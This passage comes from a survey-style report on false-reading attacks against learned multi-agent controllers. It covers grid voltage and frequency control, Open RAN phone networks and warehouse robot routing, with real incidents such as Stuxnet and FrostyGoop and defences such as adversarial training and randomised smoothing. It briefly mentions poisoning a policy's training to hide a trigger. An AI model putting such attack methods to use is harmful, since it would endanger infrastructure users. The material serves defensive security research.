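| Conventional, local readings only | 13.3% | 13.3% |
| Learned, A2C method | 6.8% | 8.9% |
| Learned, PPO method | 4.8% | 6.6% |

An attacker did not need to know which controller the operator used. Attacks trained on a conventional controller did more harm to the learned controllers than attacks trained on them directly. Shereen and colleagues think this is because conventional controllers respond more smoothly, which makes them easier to train against. The learned controllers may therefore be somewhat less safe than the middle column suggests, but they still did much better than the conventional ones in the last column. Altering two generators' readings did almost as much harm as altering all four.

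Each learned controller used its own readings, so a false value could not pass directly to a neighbour. This can't fully explain why the learned controllers did better, because the conventional controller that used only local readings did much worse.

The result does not extend to every team. Taher and Sarwat (2026), in *Vulnerability Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning-Based Distributed Secondary Voltage Control in Microgrids*, simulated six inverters whose agents rely on shared measurements and communication. The team worked satisfactorily in normal conditions but became unstable when an attacker falsified either the measurements or the voltage commands.

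Robustness also depends on the training method. In the large comparison by Li and colleagues, which included three voltage-control tasks, MAPPO and HAPPO were more robust to false observations, while MADDPG was more robust to altered actions. Together, these experiments do not show that learned voltage control is generally more or less robust than conventional control. An operator would have to test the specific controller with the inputs it will use.

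### From one area to its neighbours

The clearest test of how a false reading spreads through a grid team concerns frequency rather than voltage. A grid's frequency falls when demand exceeds generation and rises when generation exceeds demand. Large grids are divided into areas, and each area corrects its own generation using the *area control error*:

ACE = ΔP + βΔf

ΔP is the unplanned flow of power to or from neighbouring areas, Δf is the frequency error, and β is a fixed weight. In *Securing Cyber-Physical LFC Systems*, Dini, Sheshyekani and Dagdougui trained one agent for each of three areas on the 39-point test grid. They then added small random errors only to the first area's frequency and power-flow readings.

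Control deteriorated badly in the attacked area. The disturbance spread through the shared power lines to the other two areas, even though their readings were correct. It lasted several seconds longer than the attack because each agent's inputs include a running total of past errors.

Dini and colleagues then retrained the agents for 100 simulated runs, using false readings chosen to lower the predicted reward. The retrained team kept frequency close to normal when all three areas had random errors at once, which is encouraging, but the test did not include a designed attack. The researchers had also trained the team with MADDPG, the method that did worse with false observations in the tests by Li and colleagues.

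Something similar has happened on a real grid without an attacker or a learned policy. In January 2019, a measurement of the power flowing between Germany and Austria froze at an old value. The German controller kept correcting for a flow that was no longer there, which lowered the frequency across continental Europe for long periods. On the evening of 10 January, the error coincided with a routine dip in frequency, which fell to about 49.8 Hz, low enough that France cut supply to industrial customers that had agreed to such interruptions.

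### Training against false voltages

Chung and Zhang (2026), in *Utilizing Adversarial Training for Robust Voltage Control*, report the most striking improvement from training on false readings. Their controller is a single agent that makes one decision an hour for a whole local network, which has 123 connection points, 20 solar installations, batteries, capacitors and adjustable transformers. The white-box attacker alters the voltage readings to push the controller towards the action with the lowest expected reward. One version of the attack calculates the change in a single step, and a stronger version refines it 20 times.

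| Training | Violations, no attack | Violations, one-step attack | Violations, refined attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| True readings only | 650 | 3,000 | 5,437 |
| Practice against one-step attack | – | 0 | 257 |
| Practice against refined attack | – | 0 | 0 |

A violation is one connection point outside the 5% limits for one hour, and each figure covers 50 simulated days. The one-step attack lowered the untrained controller's reward more than the refined attack did but caused fewer violations, so reward was a poor measure of safety here too.

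The results showing zero violations should be treated with some caution. The original controller was a weak starting point, since it broke the limits 650 times even with true readings. The tests used variations on only three daily patterns of demand and the same two attacks that the researchers had used in training. It is also odd that the controller avoided every violation when its voltage readings could be wrong by 0.1, which is the full width of the permitted range if 1 is the normal voltage. The attacks did not change its other inputs, including the battery levels and previous device settings, so it may have learned to rely on those and largely ignore the voltages. If so, it would work less well on days with unusual demand.

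### Congestion tests and AI4REALNET

Chen and colleagues also attacked a single learned agent that changed a grid's topology to prevent overloads. The attack altered the agent's observations and cut its average reward from 202 to 42, while random noise of the same size cut it to 169. The results varied greatly between runs. The agent also performed poorly without an attack, keeping the grid running for only about 18 steps on average, compared with about 5 under attack. The experiment was an early warning, but it provides little evidence about how a good controller would perform.

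AI4REALNET, an EU-funded project on AI for power grids, railways and air traffic, has since tested a stronger agent. The work started from a gap in the EU's AI Act, which requires high-risk systems to be robust but does not specify how to measure robustness. *On the Definition of Robustness and Resilience of AI Agents* (Tjhay, Bessa and Paulos, 2025) proposes measures of both. The robustness measures compare reward, the time before the grid fails and the actions chosen, with and without false readings. The resilience measures cover how far performance falls and how long it takes to recover.

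The results are averages over 35 runs on a small test grid with 14 connection points. Each run could last up to 28 days, or 8,064 five-minute steps.

| False readings | Actions changed per 1,000 steps | Time before grid failure, compared with normal |
|---|---|---|
| Random faults, with a 20% chance of a new one at each step | 6.1 | about 95% |
| Every reading altered by up to 10% at every step | 1.7 | over 90% |
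| Readings and moments chosen by a learned attacker | 53.4 | under 30% |

The learned attacker changed only about one action in 19, but it timed the changes well, and total reward and reward per action both fell below 30% of normal. Constant small changes to every reading had little effect, so a test using only those would have made the agent look safe.

However, this attacker could change readings by up to 10% and also replace as many as three with zero or a very large number. A simple plausibility check might catch those replacements. The simulation also carried out every action the agent chose, whereas AI4REALNET's proposed grid assistant only recommends actions to a human operator, who can refuse them or ask for an explanation.

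Recovery was uneven. In one run, the grid took about 20 steps (100 minutes) to return to its normal state after the first disturbance, but about 200 steps (nearly 17 hours) after a second, smaller one.

AI4REALNET's railway work concerns rescheduling. When a train breaks down on a busy network, staff have to reroute and delay other trains within minutes, and they still do most of this by hand. Mussi and colleagues give the example of the Swiss network, which has more than 12,000 switches, 32,000 signals and about 1.32 million passengers a day. Researchers have trained teams of agents to coordinate train movements in a simulator called Flatland. AI4REALNET plans for an AI system to revise the timetable while a human operator constantly monitors it.

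A false report of a train's position could produce a bad timetable and hours of delay. It should not cause a collision, because a separate signalling safety system, the interlocking, blocks conflicting routes regardless of the timetable. The interlocking relies on its own track sensors, so an attacker would also have to make those sensors give false readings to cause a collision.

By September 2025, the project had defined 62 performance indicators and 12 test scenarios, according to CORDIS's *AI for REAL-world NETwork operation*, an official EU summary. It had also built test programs that imitate cyberattacks and equipment failures in each of the three fields. The demonstrations ran in simulators.

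### What runs on real grids

The best-known use of a learned controller on a real grid is in the Chinese province of Jiangsu. *On Training Effective Reinforcement Learning Agents for Real-time Power Grid Operation* (2020) describes a prototype in the control centre of the provincial grid company. The prototype exchanged data with the company's energy management system every five minutes and took less than 20 milliseconds to calculate how to correct voltages and reduce losses.

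The paper describes the Jiangsu prototype as "deployed", which suggests more than the evidence supports. The reported tests used snapshots of the actual grid and do not establish that the software controlled equipment directly. The project page *Grid Mind*, by the engineer Jiajun Duan, describes a similar learned controller as helping operators make decisions. The safest reading is that the Jiangsu prototype advised people. Public accounts do not make clear whether it is still in use in 2026.

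There appears to be no public example of a learned team controlling voltage on a live public grid. Inverters in service adjust their reactive power automatically, but they normally follow fixed curves. Research on learned teams continues on standard test systems. Sun, Xiao and colleagues (2026) used two, with 33 and 141 connection points, to test a design that keeps working when the grid's layout changes.

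### Wrong readings in heating, uranium and solar plants

False readings can disrupt industrial systems even when their controllers follow fixed rules rather than learned policies. In January 2024, attackers used malware later named FrostyGoop against a district heating company in Lviv, Ukraine. According to the security firm Dragos, they made the heating controllers report inaccurate measurements, which caused the system to malfunction. More than 600 apartment buildings lost heating for almost two days in freezing weather.

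The Stuxnet software, discovered in 2010, used false readings to hide an attack. While it drove uranium centrifuges in Iran at damaging speeds, it played recordings of normal operation to the monitoring system, so staff saw nothing wrong on their screens.

Devices that share a weakness can fail together by accident. During a wildfire in California in August 2016, faults on power lines briefly distorted the electrical signal. Many solar inverters that measured frequency in a similar way misread the distortion as a dangerously low frequency and shut down, although the grid's true frequency had hardly changed. Other inverters stopped because of low voltage, and the grid lost about 1,200 MW of solar power in all.

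Counts of past false data injections are hard to use because the term covers quite different acts. *Adversarial Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Proactive False Data Injection Detection* (Chen, Nguyen and Hassanaly, 2024) cites fifteen over ten years, but its own simulated attacker changes the settings of inverters rather than the readings. An intruder with enough access may not need to falsify readings. In December 2015, attackers cut power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine by taking over operators' computers and opening the circuit breakers remotely.

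### What relays and operators would still catch

A *protection relay* measures current or voltage at its own location and opens a circuit breaker if the value passes a limit. Relays usually act within a fraction of a second for a short circuit, and more slowly for an overload. They do not need the control centre's data, so a false reading sent to a learned policy would not normally affect them. If the false reading caused the policy to overload a line, a relay would disconnect the line before the overload damaged it.

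Relays protect lines from overload, but they can cut off a town's power even when they all work correctly. In the town with two supply lines, the attacker hid an overload on line A. If a relay then disconnects A, all 100 MW moves to line B. If B also has a limit of 60 MW, its relay disconnects it too, and the town loses power.

Voltage protection can spread a failure in the same way. On 28 April 2025, rising voltage caused power stations in Spain to disconnect one after another. Some had been absorbing reactive power, so losing them pushed the voltage higher, and within seconds most of Spain and Portugal had no electricity. Investigators found no sign of a cyberattack. The blackout shows that voltage control can have far more serious consequences on a national grid than in the local networks Wang and colleagues had in mind.

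Relays would also not react to slow or moderate harm, such as a voltage 6% too high, higher line losses, or a transformer that wears out because the policy keeps adjusting it. Many modern relays are themselves computers with remote access. Chen and colleagues cite an Idaho National Laboratory test, made public in 2007, in which manipulated relays threw a generator out of step with the grid.

Human operators are best able to check an agent's recommendations on congestion, where they may have several minutes to run their own calculation. They have almost no chance to check frequency control, which acts within seconds, and nobody watches thousands of rooftop inverters individually. Some learned agents can warn an operator when they cannot solve a problem, and one research competition gave points for this. Such warnings would help in an unfamiliar situation, but much less if false readings made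 conditions look normal.

An operator's judgement also depends on the control room's software. On 14 August 2003, the alarm system of an Ohio electricity company failed, and its operators did not realise for more than an hour. The regional coordinator's state estimator was unavailable for much of that afternoon, at first because it had the wrong status for one line. The operators did not understand what was happening as power lines failed one after another, and about 50 million people in the United States and Canada lost power.

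## Mobile phone networks and warehouse robots

Neighbouring cells in a mobile phone network share radio spectrum, and warehouse robots share floor space. A controller that optimises only for its own phones or robot can leave less spectrum or space for the others, so researchers have proposed controllers that learn to cooperate. The two applications differ most in who can supply the controllers' data. A mobile network relies partly on measurements from millions of phones that the operator does not own. Warehouse robots work in a closed building, and one company usually controls both the robots and the software that directs them.

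### How one phone cell affects the next

A cell is the area that one base-station antenna serves. A learned controller can tilt the antenna, change its power, divide radio capacity among phones or switch off a lightly used cell to save energy. Phones measure and report the signals from their own and neighbouring cells. The base station adds figures such as the number of connected phones and their data rates.

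An antenna 30 metres above flat ground and tilted 4° below the horizontal points at a spot about 430 metres away. At 8°, the spot is about 210 metres away. The steeper tilt gives phones near the mast a stronger signal and reduces interference in the next cell, but phones at the edge of the cell may lose service.

The quality of a phone's connection depends on

SINR = S / (I + N)

where S is the strength of its own cell's signal, I is the interference from other cells and N is background noise. Suppose S is 4 and both I and N are 1, so the ratio is 2. A false report of poor coverage then leads the neighbouring cell to double its power. I rises to 2 and the ratio falls to 1.33. The most data a channel can carry is proportional to log₂(1 + SINR), so the phone's maximum data rate drops by 23%, although its own cell received only true readings.

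Lin and colleagues listed base-station control among the uses of cooperative learning that made attacks on teams of trained agents worth studying. In *Coordinated Reinforcement Learning for Optimizing Mobile Network Configuration* (2021), researchers at the equipment maker Ericsson trained simulated antennas to set their tilts while accounting for the tilts of neighbouring antennas.

### Programs from outside suppliers

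Operators have traditionally bought a base station's equipment and control software from one supplier. Open RAN, a set of standards for the radio part of a mobile network, lets them combine products from several. It also adds controllers that can run third-party programs called xApps, which act within about 10 milliseconds to a second, and rApps, which act more slowly. *Plan2Cleanse* (2026) lists resource allocation, scheduling and handover (moving a phone between cells) among the tasks for apps trained by reinforcement learning.

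False measurements could enter at several points. A modified phone can report signal strengths it never measured. A false base station can imitate a real cell, and nearby phones may include its signal in their reports. A hijacked base station can misreport its own load. *Black-Box Evasion Attacks on Data-Driven Open RAN Apps* (2025) warns that open interfaces and third-party apps running side by side also give attackers new ways to reach the machine-learning apps.

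One phone that sends a false report has little effect on a cell-wide average. If 200 phones share a cell and one reports a data rate of zero instead of a typical value, the average falls by only 0.5%. A false report can more easily distort the decisions of a controller designed to protect the worst-served phones. In a cell with 20 phones, the worst-served 5% is a single phone, so one false report can determine the figure for that group.

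### Experiments with false measurements

In *Rogue Cell* (2025), Aizikovich, Mimran and colleagues studied a network in which different operators run different cells and one operator falsifies its cell's performance figures to attract more phones. They connected a simulated radio network to the Open RAN community's actual controller software. In that software, a learned model predicts the data rate a phone would get in each cell, and a separate rule decides whether to move the phone. The hostile cell obtained 248.5% more phones than it should have.

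*Jamming Smarter, Not Harder* (2025) describes the outcome as unfair resource allocation. Phone users could also get worse service, because a cell that attracts phones by reporting false figures may not have the capacity to serve them. Aizikovich and colleagues trained a detector on reports from across the network, and it classified 99.2% of cases correctly, but they tested it only in the same simulated network.

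The survey *Deep Reinforcement Learning for 6G AI-RAN* (2026) cites an attack on a controller that learned by trial and error, described in *Enhancing O-RAN Security* (2024). Researchers at Intel trained the controller to decide which cell each phone should use, and it raised the data rate of the worst-served 5% of phones by 54% on average. Limited changes to its inputs, some made over the air, then cut that rate by up to half. Half of 154% is 77%, so in the worst case those phones' data rate could be about a quarter lower than under conventional control without an attack. False readings can also affect conventional control, so this comparison somewhat overstates the disadvantage of learning.

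*Black-Box Evasion Attacks on Data-Driven Open RAN Apps* shows that keeping the model secret is weak protection here as well. The attacker trains a surrogate of the victim's model and prepares changes in advance that work on many inputs, because an xApp may have to act before the attacker could calculate a change for each one. The tests covered an app that classifies interference and another that saves power. If false readings made a busy cell look idle, a power-saving app might switch it off.

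An attacker can also poison training to hide a trigger in the policy before an operator installs it. *ORAN-DEFEND* (2026) proposes a way to detect such policies and clean their inputs.

The programs attacked in these experiments each manage many phones or cells, so the results do not show how an error would spread among separate cell controllers that had trained together.

### Which operators use learned control

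No operator appears to have described a live network whose cells run policies that were trained together. Ericsson says it used reinforcement learning to adjust antenna tilt and power in the network of the Swiss operator Swisscom, and that transmitted power fell by about a fifth. Rakuten Mobile in Japan has announced AI-based energy saving through an Open RAN controller in its commercial network, but its public descriptions do not establish that the software was trained by reinforcement learning. It is unclear how many decisions either system still makes without human approval in 2026.

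Equipment that allows third-party control is spreading faster than evidence that operators use it for that purpose. In 2023 the US operator AT&T set a target of carrying 70% of its wireless traffic over Open RAN-capable equipment by late 2026. Such equipment can work with outside programs, but an operator may choose not to run any.

### Lost coverage and emergency calls

Most false measurements would probably cause slow connections or dropped calls. The serious danger is that a phone has no usable signal when someone needs to call an ambulance. Networks can give emergency calls priority when a cell is crowded, but this does not help a phone that the cell no longer reaches.

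In many countries, a phone can make an emergency call through a rival operator's network if it detects that its own is unavailable. This safeguard failed for some callers in November 2023, when a fault disabled the network of the Australian operator Optus and 2,145 people could not reach the emergency number. Some Optus base stations kept transmitting after losing their connection to the rest of the network, so phones stayed connected to them instead of switching. No attacker or learned policy was involved. False readings might cause a similar problem on a much smaller scale if they left a cell weak but still transmitting.

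An operator can limit the damage with fixed rules, such as restricting tilt and power to a safe range and forbidding the software from switching off the only cell covering an area. These rules do not depend on current measurements, so a false reading cannot relax them.

### How warehouse robots avoid one another

Routing software usually divides a warehouse floor into squares. Two robots may not occupy the same square at once, or swap squares, since they would collide on the way. Finding the best routes for a large fleet takes too long, so planners look for good routes instead.

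*Learning-guided Prioritized Planning for Lifelong Multi-Agent Path Finding in Warehouse Automation* (Zheng, Ma and colleagues, 2026) uses prioritised planning, in which software ranks the robots and finds a route for the first. It then plans for the second, treating each square on the first route as blocked at the moment the first robot will be there, and continues down the list. The order matters because an early choice can trap a later robot, and even ten robots can be ranked in 3,628,800 ways.

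Large commercial robot fleets mostly follow plans from a central optimiser. Amazon Science's *How Amazon robots navigate congestion* describes typical buildings with 4,000 or more robots, where cloud computers plan each robot's path along virtual one-way streets and keep updating the plan. Symbotic, a supplier of automated warehouses, says its software replans about every five seconds on hundreds of processor cores.

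### What DeepFleet does

Amazon's DeepFleet is the best-known attempt to apply large neural networks to warehouse fleets. Amazon said in its 2025 announcement that DeepFleet "will coordinate" its robots and cut their travel time by 10%. Amazon's technical paper describes something more modest than the learned team controlling a fleet that the announcement suggests.

*DeepFleet* (2025) presents four models that predict how robots will move. The models' inputs include each robot's position, heading, destination and load. The most accurate model learned to imitate recorded movements and had no shared reward to maximise. A central coordinator gives the robots their tasks. The researchers tested the models' predictions 60 seconds ahead, using seven days of data from seven warehouse floors left out of training.

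| Model | Parameters | Average position error | Error in predicted congestion delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot-centric, uses each robot's surroundings | 97 million | 8.7 m | 3.4% |
| Graph-floor, treats the floor as a network | 13 million | 10.8 m | 14.2% |
| Robot-floor, gives every robot the whole floor | 840 million | 16.1 m | 9.6% |
| Image-floor, treats the floor as a picture | 900 million | 25.0 m | 186.6% |

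The position error is calculated after allowing for differences in timing, so the true error at a given moment may be larger. Even an error of 8.7 metres is far too large to predict whether a particular square will be free, but it may be small enough to predict a traffic jam. In the robot-centric model's simulated runs, a fixed rule makes a robot wait if another has already reserved the square it needs.

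The paper lists adaptive routing and rescheduling as applications that Amazon hopes to develop, and does not measure the 10% saving. Amazon Science's *Amazon builds first foundation model for multirobot coordination* is inconsistent about what DeepFleet does now. It says that DeepFleet can already help assign tasks and steer robots around congestion, with a 10% gain in efficiency, but ends by describing congestion prediction as the initial use and task assignment as a longer-term goal. The safest conclusion is that DeepFleet makes predictions and may advise the planner. Public evidence does not show that it commands robots.

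Amazon's later research also builds on central planning. In *Model-Free Adaptive Parameter Tuning for Efficient Multi-Robot Warehouse Operations*, Tokekar, Benosman and colleagues (2026) keep a conventional search program and adjust its settings according to how many shelves the robots deliver. One setting controls whether robots move obstructing shelves to another block or shuffle them within the same one. In simulation, deliveries rose by 5.0% on average across different floors and fleet sizes, and by 8.4% when half the workstations closed during a run. A misleading delivery count could shift such a setting the wrong way for a whole floor, though only within a fixed range. *Lazy gas, hot gas, and a thousand robots* (Khan, November 2026) presents another mathematical approach to routing, based on optimal transport, the study of how to move things most efficiently from one arrangement to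 another.

### Learned routing elsewhere

The system by Zheng and colleagues comes closer to learned control. A neural network trained by reinforcement learning chooses the priority order, and the conventional planner finds the routes. A bad order could cause delays, but the planner would still reject routes that conflict. But the planner relies on reported positions, so it cannot prevent a collision with a robot whose reported position is wrong.

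According to MIT News' *AI system learns to keep warehouse robot traffic running smoothly*, the system delivered about 25% more packages per robot than traditional algorithms and a random search. The paper reports the 25% gain only over the same planner using random priorities. The system has run only in simulation, and MIT News describes it as far from deployment. Symbotic funded the work and two of its employees are co-authors, but that does not mean its warehouses use the method.

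There is no clear public evidence that any large warehouse operator uses routing policies that were trained together. Nebula's *Amazon patents robot coordination using machine learning* describes a patent for robots that plan their own paths with a learned model, but companies patent many designs they never use. Such robots would need careful testing. In simulations from Ahmed's *Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding under Observation Attacks* (2026), false observations cut the success rate of one shared routing policy from 95.8% to 2.5%. Human review also slows adoption. *Late Autumn* (2026), which uses AI agents to rewrite a planner for one warehouse, says that a change reaches real robots only after an engineer understands and trusts it.

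### Ways into a closed building

Amazon says its Hercules robots find their position by reading floor markers, in areas that only authorised specialists may enter. The robots in *CARVS* (2026) use lidar and continuously send their positions to a central planner. A false satellite signal would not affect either design. Unlike a phone user, who can submit signal measurements, a passer-by cannot submit position reports.

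| Who might interfere | Mobile network | Warehouse |
|---|---|---|
| A customer | Can send false measurements from a modified phone | Can place and cancel orders, but cannot report a robot's position |
| Someone nearby with a transmitter | Can imitate a cell that phones then report | Might block wireless links, but would find it harder to forge a valid message |
| An outside software supplier | May provide an app with access to measurements from many cells | May have remote access to the planner or the stock records |
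| Someone on site | Could tamper with an unattended base station | Could move floor markers or connect to the internal network |

Suppliers are probably the most important route into a warehouse's systems, because an attacker can reach them without entering the building. In November 2024, ransomware hit Blue Yonder, a supplier of logistics software, and disrupted the warehouse systems that the British supermarket chain Morrisons used for fresh food. The attackers were able to delay deliveries without falsifying a robot's readings.

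Robots depend more on the network when their sensing is moved off-board. *Multi-Robot Planning and Control from CCTV Camera Networks in a Real Warehouse* (2026) describes tests of four robots with their onboard sensors removed. One server tracked them through 30 overhead cameras and sent speed commands over Wi-Fi. An intruder in that server could misdirect every robot, and none of the robots could detect an obstacle on its own.

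### Delay, cost and injury

If the planner received a false position for one robot, it might send another into an occupied square. A robot with a working obstacle sensor should stop, but others would queue behind it. MIT News reports that congestion or a collision can force a company to shut a whole warehouse for hours. Collisions can also start fires, as happened in July 2021 when three robots collided at a south-east London warehouse run by the British online grocer Ocado.

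*CARVS* treats collisions between people and robots as negligible because its robots reliably detect workers and people can step out of the way. That assumption covers normal operation but not an attack on the sensors. The risk from an attack would be greatest where robots share space with staff, as Amazon's Proteus does, or when a specialist enters a restricted floor to clear a fault. In those situations, the main independent safety layer is an onboard sensor that can stop the robot without input from the planner.

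Collisions may cause only a minority of injuries in robotic warehouses. In 2020 the news organisation Reveal reported that Amazon's internal records showed serious injuries were about 50% more common at its robotic warehouses than at its conventional ones. Workers attributed this to the faster pace of picking, while Amazon disputed that its robots made the work less safe. Routing errors that delivered shelves in bursts could add to the pressure on workers.

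## Safeguards in the sensors, the policy and the surrounding system

A warehouse robot's obstacle sensor, a traffic signal's conflict monitor and a power line's protection relay all act after a false reading has led to a bad decision. Engineers can also intervene earlier, by making readings harder to falsify or training policies to tolerate false ones. Most of these safeguards still let an attacker cause delays or loss of service.

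| Safeguard | What it can stop | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Signed messages | Messages that an outsider forges or alters | False data from a legitimate sender; jamming |
| Authenticated satellite data | Invented satellite messages | Genuine signals that someone rebroadcasts late; jamming |
| Comparison of independent sensors | Large errors in one sensor | Small or slowly growing errors; faults common to all the sensors |
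| Training on false readings | Attacks similar to those in training | Larger or different attacks |
| Certified smoothing | Any small enough change, for one decision | Larger changes; bad decisions on true readings |
| Action filter | Commands outside set limits | Harmful commands within the limits |
| Fallback controller | Continued control by a misled policy | Poorer service; deliberate triggering |
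| Hand-over to a person | Errors that the person can recognise in time | Fast failures; many requests at once |

### Signed messages

A digital signature is a number that the sender computes from a message and a secret key. The receiver checks it with a matching public key, and the check fails if anyone has altered the message or signed it with a different key. A timestamp lets the receiver reject old messages that an attacker has recorded and replayed. Signatures would expose the bit-flipping attack by Wu and colleagues, but the robots would then have to manage without the altered messages.

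Many control systems do not sign their messages. The ADS-B broadcasts that airliners send carry no signature, and neither do messages in Modbus, the 1979 industrial protocol that the FrostyGoop malware used against heating controllers in Lviv. CISA notes that many industrial sites rely on older equipment with little computing capacity, which would make signatures hard to add.

A signature shows who sent a message but not whether the message is true. If a drone's receiver accepts a false satellite position, the drone will sign and broadcast that position like any other. An attacker who controls a connected car can sign false lidar data with the car's key.

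Signatures can limit how many vehicles one transmitter can imitate, but only if each vehicle has few valid identities. The American design for signed vehicle messages gives each car at least 20 certificates valid in the same week, so that nobody can track the car by a fixed identity. An attacker who extracted 20 certificates could imitate 20 cars. In the Cologne simulation, that many false vehicles, ten in each of two lanes, tripled waiting times. The issuing authority can revoke the certificates, but only after someone has noticed the fraud.

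### Authenticated satellite signals

Galileo, the EU's satellite navigation system, has run an authentication service since July 2025. Each satellite sends its navigation data with a short code computed from a secret key, then broadcasts the key about 30 seconds later. The receiver uses the key to check the earlier code, which a forger could not have computed before the key was public. The receiver also needs a roughly accurate clock of its own, because otherwise a forger could wait for the key and pass off new data as old. Ordinary civil GPS signals have no equivalent.

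The service authenticates the data in the signal, but a receiver calculates its position from the signal's arrival time. An attacker who records a genuine signal and rebroadcasts it 0.2 microseconds late makes the satellite appear 60 metres further away, and the authentication code is still correct. Authentication also cannot restore a signal that a jammer has drowned out.

### Comparing independent sensors

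A second sensor can reveal a false reading even when the message carrying it is genuine. Suppose a drone measures its position along a route by satellite, with a typical error (standard deviation) of 3 metres, and by camera, with a typical error of 4 metres. If the errors are independent, the difference between the two measurements has a standard deviation of √(3² + 4²) = 5 metres. An alarm set at three standard deviations, or 15 metres, would almost always detect a 60-metre spoof, but would detect a 5-metre shift in only about 2% of checks.

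The alarm would also go off in about 0.27% of checks when nothing was wrong. A fleet of 100 drones, each checking once a second, would have about 970 false alarms an hour. Engineers can require several alarms in a row, but this gives an attacker more time.

When two sensors disagree, a drone needs a third sensor, or a rule about which to trust, to decide which one is wrong. The sensors also have to be independent in practice. Navigation software often uses satellite positions to correct the drift of its inertial sensors, so a fake satellite signal that changes slowly enough can pull both estimates off course together. Cars that share sensor data have a similar problem, because detectors that catch an invented car miss most small shifts in a real car's reported position.

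### Training on false readings

In adversarial training, software searches for changes to an observation that would mislead the policy, then trains the policy to act well despite them. Ahmed applied this to the path-finding team whose success rate had collapsed under false observations. Four simulated robots, all running the same policy, have 64 steps to reach their goals on an 8-by-8 grid with obstacles in about a tenth of its squares. Each robot receives 75 numbers, which mark the obstacles, the other robots and the direction of its goal in a 5-by-5 window around it. The white-box attacker can change all of these numbers for every robot at each step, within a budget.

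Ahmed's first method replaces about 30% of the training observations with false ones. It also penalises the policy if small random or deliberately harmful changes to an observation alter its action probabilities. The method generates the false observations by attacking a frozen copy of the original policy. In early experiments, the attacker adapted along with the policy, and the policy soon stopped exploring alternative actions.

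The second method continues training with a smoothing term that favours policies whose actions stay the same when random noise disturbs the observation. The table gives the share of robots that reached their goals.

| Training | No attack | Average of 21 disturbances | Worst of the 21 | Repeated search, budget 0.20 | Repeated search, budget 0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.8% | 73.3% | 2.5% | 72.5% | 42.5% |
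| With false observations | 96.7% | 92.4% | 59.2% | 79.2% | 68.3% |
| With false observations and smoothing | 95.0% | 94.8% | 77.5% | 82.5% | 75.8% |

The loss in normal performance was negligible. Each test used 30 runs with four robots, so a difference of 0.8 percentage points is one robot in 120. Ahmed repeated the smoothing stage three times, and the worst-case result ranged from 72.5% to 84.2%.

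The size of the benefit is less certain. The 2.5% result came from an attack that calculates its changes in a single step, with a budget of 0.20. A longer search from five starting points should be more harmful, yet at the same budget the ordinary policy still succeeded 72.5% of the time. Both attacks are designed only to change each robot's next action, which does not always make the team fail. Against the longer search, the combined method added 10 percentage points at a budget of 0.20 and 33 at 0.30, compared with 75 in the headline result.

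Rounding every number in the observations might also have worked as a much simpler defence. True observations in this simulation contain only zeros and ones, so rounding would undo any change smaller than 0.5. Ahmed left this step out to test training alone. The designed attacks at these budgets could not create a complete false obstacle, because that would require changing a 0 to a 1. Ahmed did not test larger maps or teams.

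Policies trained against one attack can do much worse under another, as happened with the voltage controller built by Chung and Zhang and some of the drone policies tested by Panda and colleagues. The StarCraft teams that learned to withstand the Wolfpack attack might therefore still lose to a different attacker. Even against the kind of attack used in training, the gain can be modest, as in the drone separation study by Zongo and colleagues.

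### A certified bound

Testing cannot rule out a stronger attack that nobody has tried. A certified bound is a proof that covers every change up to a certain size. One way to obtain it is *randomised smoothing*. At each step, the software makes many copies of the observation, adds different random noise to each, runs the policy on all of them and takes the most common action.

Suppose the noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and the winning action has a probability p of more than one half. No change to the observation shorter than R can then alter the winner, where

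R = σ Φ⁻¹(p)

Here Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. The length of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each number.

The proof works because a change of length d moves the centre of the noise, but the old and new distributions of noisy observations still overlap. The winner's probability therefore cannot fall below Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ), which stays above one half as long as d is less than R.

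Ahmed uses σ = 0.10. If p is 0.9, Φ⁻¹(p) is about 1.28 and R is 0.128. A change of length 0.05 could then reduce the winning action's probability to 78% at worst, so the action would stay the same.

The average certified radius R was 0.088 for the ordinary policy and 0.141 for the one trained with smoothing. Both are too small for the certificate to cover either attack. Changing all 75 numbers by 0.20 is a change of length 0.20 × √75, or 1.73, about twelve times the larger radius. Adding a single complete false obstacle is a change of length 1.

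The proof also covers only one decision by one robot, while a run can involve 256 decisions. It applies only to a policy that uses the noise and the vote, and adding them cut normal success to about 65%. Ahmed therefore used the policies without them and treated R as a measure of each policy's stability.

A stable action can still be a bad one, since a robot that always waited would have an unlimited certified radius but never reach its goal. In one experiment, Ahmed trained a new policy to imitate a robust one while maximizing R. The average R rose to 0.207, but even without an attack only 57.5% of robots reached their goals, because the new policy got into situations that its training examples did not cover.

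### Does robustness carry over?

Li and colleagues tested whether a team that withstands one kind of disturbance also withstands others. Of their 18 simulated tasks, six involve robot hands, six quadrotor drones, three traffic signals and three grid voltage. Of the 13 disturbances, six alter observations, six alter actions and one changes physical conditions such as mass or speed. The changes to observations and actions come from random noise, an attacker that picks the worst immediate change or an attacker that learns over time. Each affects either every agent slightly or one agent more strongly.

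Combining 34 training configurations, 18 tasks and 5 random seeds produced 3,060 trained teams. Each team took 27 tests: one in normal conditions, 13 under disturbance and 13 of recovery afterwards, for a total of 82,620 runs.

Robustness carried over poorly from altered actions to altered observations, and from small errors at every agent to a large error at one. Li and colleagues call these forms of robustness "uncorrelated", but their tests show only that correlations were weaker between categories than within them. The evidence is strong for different kinds of disturbance (p < 0.001) but weaker for disturbances to one agent compared with disturbances to all agents (p < 0.05). They note that earlier work fits this pattern, since M3DDPG, a method that trains teams to withstand small changes at every agent, fails against a large change at a single agent.

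One easy improvement is to choose carefully which version of a policy to keep, because robustness can continue to change after normal performance has levelled off. Li and colleagues got better results when they considered robustness in choosing a saved version than when they kept the last one. Ahmed also found that the version with the best normal performance was often fragile.

Li and colleagues used a method designed for robustness, and better training settings still raised its robustness by 65.8% on average. They chose and scored the settings on the same tasks, so the gain on a new task could be smaller.

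### Filters on actions

An action filter checks or corrects each command after the policy has chosen it. Some filters apply fixed limits, such as a minimum green time for a traffic light, while others calculate a limit from physics. For example, a car that can brake at b metres per second squared and has d metres of clear road can stop in time only if its speed is at most √(2bd), ignoring reaction time. With b = 8 and d = 25, the limit is 20 m/s. If a false reading raises d to 100, the filter allows 40 m/s, twice the safe speed. The filter therefore needs its own measurement of distance, as the factory cruise control had in the CIRCLES trial.

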